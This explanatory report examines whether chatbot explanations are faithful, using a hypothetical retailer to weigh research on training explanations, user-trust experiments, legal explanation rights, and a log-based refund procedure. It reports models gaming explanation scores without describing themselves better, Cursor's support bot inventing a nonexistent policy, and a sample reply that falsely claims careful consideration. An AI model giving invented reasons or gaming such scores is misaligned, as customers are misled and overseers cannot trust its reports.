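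Contradicting a chatbot's stated reason can change its answer even if that reason didn't produce the answer. Suppose the chatbot marks a message urgent because the customer is moving on Friday, but gives the burning smell as its reason. Adding "A burning smell is never urgent" to the prompt might still flip the answer, because chatbots tend to accept claims in a prompt. An explanation that only restates the answer could score even higher, since contradicting it amounts to instructing the model to give the other answer. Before trusting the score, the engineer should contradict a reason the chatbot didn't give and see whether the answer flips just as easily.

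### Learning to pass the test

Training has the same problem, because a model may learn to raise its score without describing itself any better. In Hase and Potts's setting, the simplest trick would be to report following every cue, but false alarms on the sentence task were too rare for the model to have been doing this. The model could also memorise what to report for the six cues used in training, but gpt-oss-120b scored 81% on six other cues that the researchers kept for testing. When they left out the rewriting step and used only reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, the score levelled off at around 67% and the reasoning grew from 137 words to 187. A smaller model trained on exam questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on three datasets it had not trained on, so the training taught more than a few phrases.

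Other tests show that the training had a narrow effect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Every question had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and a model that had learned to report its influences in general should have done well with both kinds of cue. Training on cues also didn't help with the related questions that had no cues, and training on those questions didn't help with cues.

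Guo and colleagues ran a harder test of generalisation. While training Qwen to explain its answers to ordinary questions, they also taught it answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations. It then correctly explained its behaviour on those nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and on new nonsense questions 79.8% of the time. A model that had not been trained on the nonsense questions explained this behaviour only at chance. All the questions had the same format, so the result is evidence that the training generalises to new behaviour, but it doesn't test new kinds of explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the gains from its training method carry over to other domains, and that ordinary fine-tuning on the same data does not match them.

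A score can also fail to measure what an explanation says at all. In a code experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, the activations scored 98.6%, but the explanations described unrelated algorithms. For example, the model correctly labelled a sorting program's running time as growing with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass. In a follow-up with GPT-2, the explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

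Starting from a pretrained model didn't help, and neither did giving the activation score up to 10,000 times more weight. Ananthula and Kumarappan note that this score acts on the activations, not directly on word choice. They had also trained the model on deliberately mismatched explanations, which caused some of the failure. The experiment still shows that a near-perfect activation score can't correct bad explanations. They recommend rewarding the generated text, as Hase and Potts do.

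If a supplier offered Larkfield a chatbot trained to explain itself, the engineer should test it with influences the training probably didn't cover. She could add the note "A colleague thinks this refund should be refused" to half of a set of otherwise identical refund requests. The note should appear as the cause in the chatbot's reasoning when it changes the decision, and not otherwise.

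## Giving an explanation to a customer

Unlike an engineer, who can discard an explanation that fails a test, a customer has only the reply to help her decide whether to accept a refusal, send more information or complain. The reply will influence her whether or not its explanation is faithful, so Larkfield needs to know how explanations affect the people who read them.

### More convincing, right or wrong

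*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer and made no claim about how a model had produced it.

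The table shows how often people's final answer agreed with Theta's.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. But adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, almost as high as without sources.

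When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment were also real and relevant, whereas a chatbot's own citations may not support its answer or show what the model used to produce it.

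People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. The one about Brazil put the country's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with Theta on these three questions 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the gap.

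Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% would have asked one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it had one. This should worry Larkfield, because a customer who has been wrongly refused a refund needs to ask a follow-up question.

### Arguments for and against

Customers often can't check a chatbot's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

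The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
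| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. By Palod and colleagues' own figures, both this format and the summary helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summary helped less. They nevertheless call the two-sided format the only one that did both. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower with full reasoning (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), although they conclude that full reasoning increased it. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

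None of these differences is reliable. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of seeing both sides has a standard error of about 7 points, even before allowing for each person making several judgments. A customer who wants her money back for a kettle may also look harder for a mistake than participants did with 25 cents at stake in each judgment.

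Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how well an explanation described the AI's process. They rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They agreed most often for the one-sided argument (83.0% of cases), although it came from a model that had not produced the answer and had the least connection to the process. For the full reasoning, they agreed in 56.5% of cases. Written reasoning isn't a reliable account of the computation either, and people misread which of its steps mattered.

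Larkfield could adapt the two-sided format by telling the customer what supports a refusal and what would overturn it. For a late return, the delivery date supports the refusal, and a later delivery date or a fault in the kettle might overturn it. The customer then knows which facts to check. These exceptions should come from the written policy, because a chatbot asked to argue the other side might invent one.

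### Apologies that give a cause

Chatbots often combine an explanation with an apology. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three chatbot mistakes: getting the time of a booking wrong, citing an article that didn't exist, and suggesting nursing and teaching to a woman who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. One apology was just "I'm sorry", another focused on the harm to the user, and the third gave a cause. All three apologies were followed by the same correction.

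Overall, people preferred the apology that gave a cause, and this preference was clear for the booking. For the careers advice, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm. For the invented article, no preference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. About half of the people who chose the apology with a cause said they appreciated having an explanation. But about 12% of those who rejected it objected that it made excuses or shifted the blame, which is an understandable reaction to a chatbot that blames its training data for a sexist suggestion.

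The researchers wrote the apologies themselves, so the experiment measured what people like, without anyone having to establish whether the stated causes were true. The stated cause of the invented article was that the chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. That would also be true if the article had existed, so it doesn't explain why the chatbot got this reference wrong. The stated cause in the booking example was a time-zone difference, which a company could check against its booking log.

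If Larkfield's chatbot gives a customer the wrong returns date, the apology should contain the right date and what Larkfield will do about any loss. It should include a cause only if the records contain one. Otherwise, Larkfield can truthfully say, "We don't yet know why the chatbot gave you the wrong date," even though this is less satisfying than an unsupported explanation about training data.

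### Two chatbots that misstated the rules

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date of their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

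In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

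Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. His view fits Kim and colleagues' observation that people rarely open links. A small-claims decision from one province doesn't settle the law elsewhere, and Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it was using, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Still, Larkfield would be unwise to rely on a link to correct a false statement in the reply.

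In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, were given a false reason, whereas Moffatt had been given a false promise. The editor had begun logging people out when they switched between computers. When a user asked why, a support agent called Sam replied by email that this was expected because the company allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was a bot, and no such policy existed. Some users announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then apologised publicly and said that people could use several machines. The company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem. It later began labelling support emails written by AI.

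The invented policy did more damage than "I don't know" would have, because it made a fault look like a deliberate decision. A customer who would report a fault and wait for a fix may leave if she thinks the problem is company policy. The reason was also hard for her to refute, since for all she knew the company had adopted a new policy that week.

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page the company had already published, and Cursor's cited a rule that appeared in no policy. Someone who looked up the rule before each reply went out would have found the mistake without knowing anything about the model's internals.

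### When the law requires an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right probably doesn't cover most of what Larkfield's systems do.

The leading case on giving customers an explanation began in Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to the Austrian court that later referred the case, the information the firm gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

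*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling in case C-203/22. A company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the system used and how. Sending her an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggests it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

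"Actually applied" is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A chatbot's own reason for refusing credit would be risky to rely on, since it might describe a procedure that wasn't applied. However, the Court doesn't ask for a map of the model's internal features. It suggests explaining whether different data would have changed the result, and Larkfield can test this counterfactual with access to text alone.

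Article 86 of the EU AI Act also entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't require full automation, so it could apply even when an employee makes the final decision.

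It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. As amended, *Article 113* of the EU AI Act makes the Act as a whole apply from 2 August 2026, but delays the rules for classifying high-risk systems. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which are the ones Article 86 covers. Article 86 isn't delayed, so on a literal reading it already applies, even though it depends on classification rules that are not yet in effect. A person who invoked it today might therefore be told that no system counts as high-risk yet.

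The fields in Annex III include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Leaseurope, a European leasing-industry federation, notes that systems for judging a person's creditworthiness are also high-risk. If Larkfield let customers pay for ovens in instalments and used a model to decide who qualified, it would have to plan for both rights.

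Its present uses should fall outside both rights, because labelling a message negative, translating a reply, drafting a product description or answering a question about returns is not normally a significant decision about a person. Refusing a refund isn't in the fields that Article 86 covers, and it is also outside the GDPR right if a support agent examines the request and makes the decision herself.

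A refusal that no person reviews is harder to classify. A kettle costs little, but so did the Austrian phone contract, and a customer may have a contractual claim to her money. Larkfield would be prudent to explain automatic refusals as if the GDPR right applied. Explaining them takes little work if the company has kept the right records.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. This duty applies regardless of how important the decision is, but the disclosure doesn't explain why a customer got a particular answer.

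### Deciding what a reply may claim

For a rule as simple as a 30-day limit, Larkfield can avoid most of the problem by having a short program make the decision instead of the chatbot. The program subtracts the delivery date from the request date and refuses the refund if the result is more than 30 days. Its log records the cause of the refusal, and the chatbot only has to put that cause into words.

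If the chatbot makes the decision, Larkfield has to word its explanation more carefully, because a refusal can be consistent with the rules without being caused by them. Anyone with the records can check the statement "Your request is outside our returns period", but checking "The chatbot refused because your request was late" requires testing the chatbot.

The table sorts some possible claims by the evidence they need.

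| Claim in a reply | Evidence | What Larkfield can do |
|---|---|---|
| Our policy allows returns for 30 days after delivery | The policy in force on the day of the request | State it as fact |
| Your parcel arrived on 14 May | The delivery record | State it as fact, and invite the customer to correct it |
| The returns program refused the request because it was over the limit | The program's log | State it as fact |
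| The chatbot received the returns policy before it answered | The retrieval log | State it as fact |
| The chatbot based its answer on the returns policy | Answers after someone changes the limit in the policy | Test it first |
| The system marked your message urgent because you mentioned a burning smell | Labels with and without that sentence, over repeated runs | Test it first |
| The chatbot refused because it wanted to be fair to other customers | Only the chatbot's own text | Leave it out, or label it as the chatbot's own account |

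The retrieval log can't show whether the model used a passage. Similarly, a log of actions can show that the chatbot opened the order record at 10.42, but not that the record led to the refusal.

Larkfield could work through each reply as follows:

1. **Save the evidence when the decision is made.** For every request, store the customer's message, the instruction, the retrieved passages, the order data, the version of the model and the result. Keep the wording of the policy as it stood that day. If the supplier updates the model next month, rerunning the request won't show what the old one would have done.
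2. **Take the reason from the log.** A program fills in the rule, the dates and the result. The chatbot may make the sentence friendlier, but it may not add a reason.
3. **Test causal claims in batches.** Nobody can run an experiment for every customer. For a common type of refusal, the engineer can take 50 past requests, move each delivery date inside the limit, and run both versions 20 times, which takes 2,000 calls. Changing only the customers' names in another version adds 1,000. She should repeat the tests whenever the model, the instruction or the policy changes.
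4. **Compare the draft with the records.** A program looks for every date, amount and policy clause in the draft and holds the reply for an agent if any of them is missing from the log or the policy. This catches an invented rule, though not a real rule that doesn't apply to the case.
5. **Send disputes to a person.** The agent should see the original evidence as well as the chatbot's explanation, so that she doesn't just approve a convincing paragraph.

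The batch test supports a claim about what usually determines the chatbot's decisions. Suppose moving the delivery date changes the refusal to an approval in 48 of the 50 cases, and changing the name has no effect in any of them. Larkfield can then tell a customer that decisions on such requests usually depend on the delivery date. To explain the decision in her case, Larkfield would need to test her own request, which is worth doing if she complains.

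A chatbot's own explanation of its answer is sometimes harmless. If a customer asks why it recommended a steel kettle over a glass one, the explanation may help her choose even if it doesn't describe how the chatbot made the recommendation. Larkfield can add a line such as "This is the chatbot's own description of its answer, and we haven't checked it." None of the experiments above tested whether a label like this makes people more careful. Because even sensible-looking explanations can mislead, an unchecked one isn't suitable for explaining a refusal.

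Larkfield also has to check that the procedure works. If staff compare 300 replies with the logs and find no false reasons, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate about 5% of samples of 300 would contain none. To compare two styles of reply, the company could show volunteers invented refusals, half of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they dispute. Detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share disputed would take roughly 400 judgments of wrong refusals for each style. A satisfaction survey would cost less, but people might give higher scores to the style that persuades them to stop asking.

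### Why was my refund refused?

Suppose Larkfield now counts its 30 days from delivery, and a program applies the rule. A customer received a kettle on 14 May, no longer wants it, and asked for a refund on 20 June. The program refused, and she asks why. This is a bad reply:

> I'm so sorry for the disappointment. I carefully considered your request and everything you told me, but I felt it didn't meet our criteria. We have to apply our policies consistently to keep prices fair for all customers. I hope you understand.

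The reply is polite and seems to give a reason, but the customer can't check any of it because it names no rule or date. The careful consideration it mentions never took place; a program subtracted one date from another. The sentence about fair prices might describe why Larkfield has a returns policy, but nobody had established that, and it doesn't explain why this request failed. The closing line also discourages her from replying, although she may have evidence that the parcel arrived late.

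This one is better:

> We refused your refund because you asked for it 37 days after delivery, and our returns policy allows 30. Our records show that the kettle arrived on 14 May and that you contacted us on 20 June. We would have accepted a request made by 13 June. An automated program made this decision from the delivery date and the date you contacted us. If either date is wrong, or if the kettle is faulty, you can reply and a member of staff will review your request.

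Every statement in the second reply is supported by a record. The word "because" is justified, since the program's log contains the comparison that led to the refusal. The customer also learns what would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested. She has two specific reasons to object if either applies.

The same reply would be dishonest if the chatbot had made the decision and no one had tested it. Larkfield could still give her the dates and the policy, but it would have to leave out the "because" and the sentence about the program. If the dates did not justify the refusal, a member of staff should decide the request afresh. The reply should then give the new decision with that person's reasons, and admit that Larkfield can't establish why the chatbot refused the first time.
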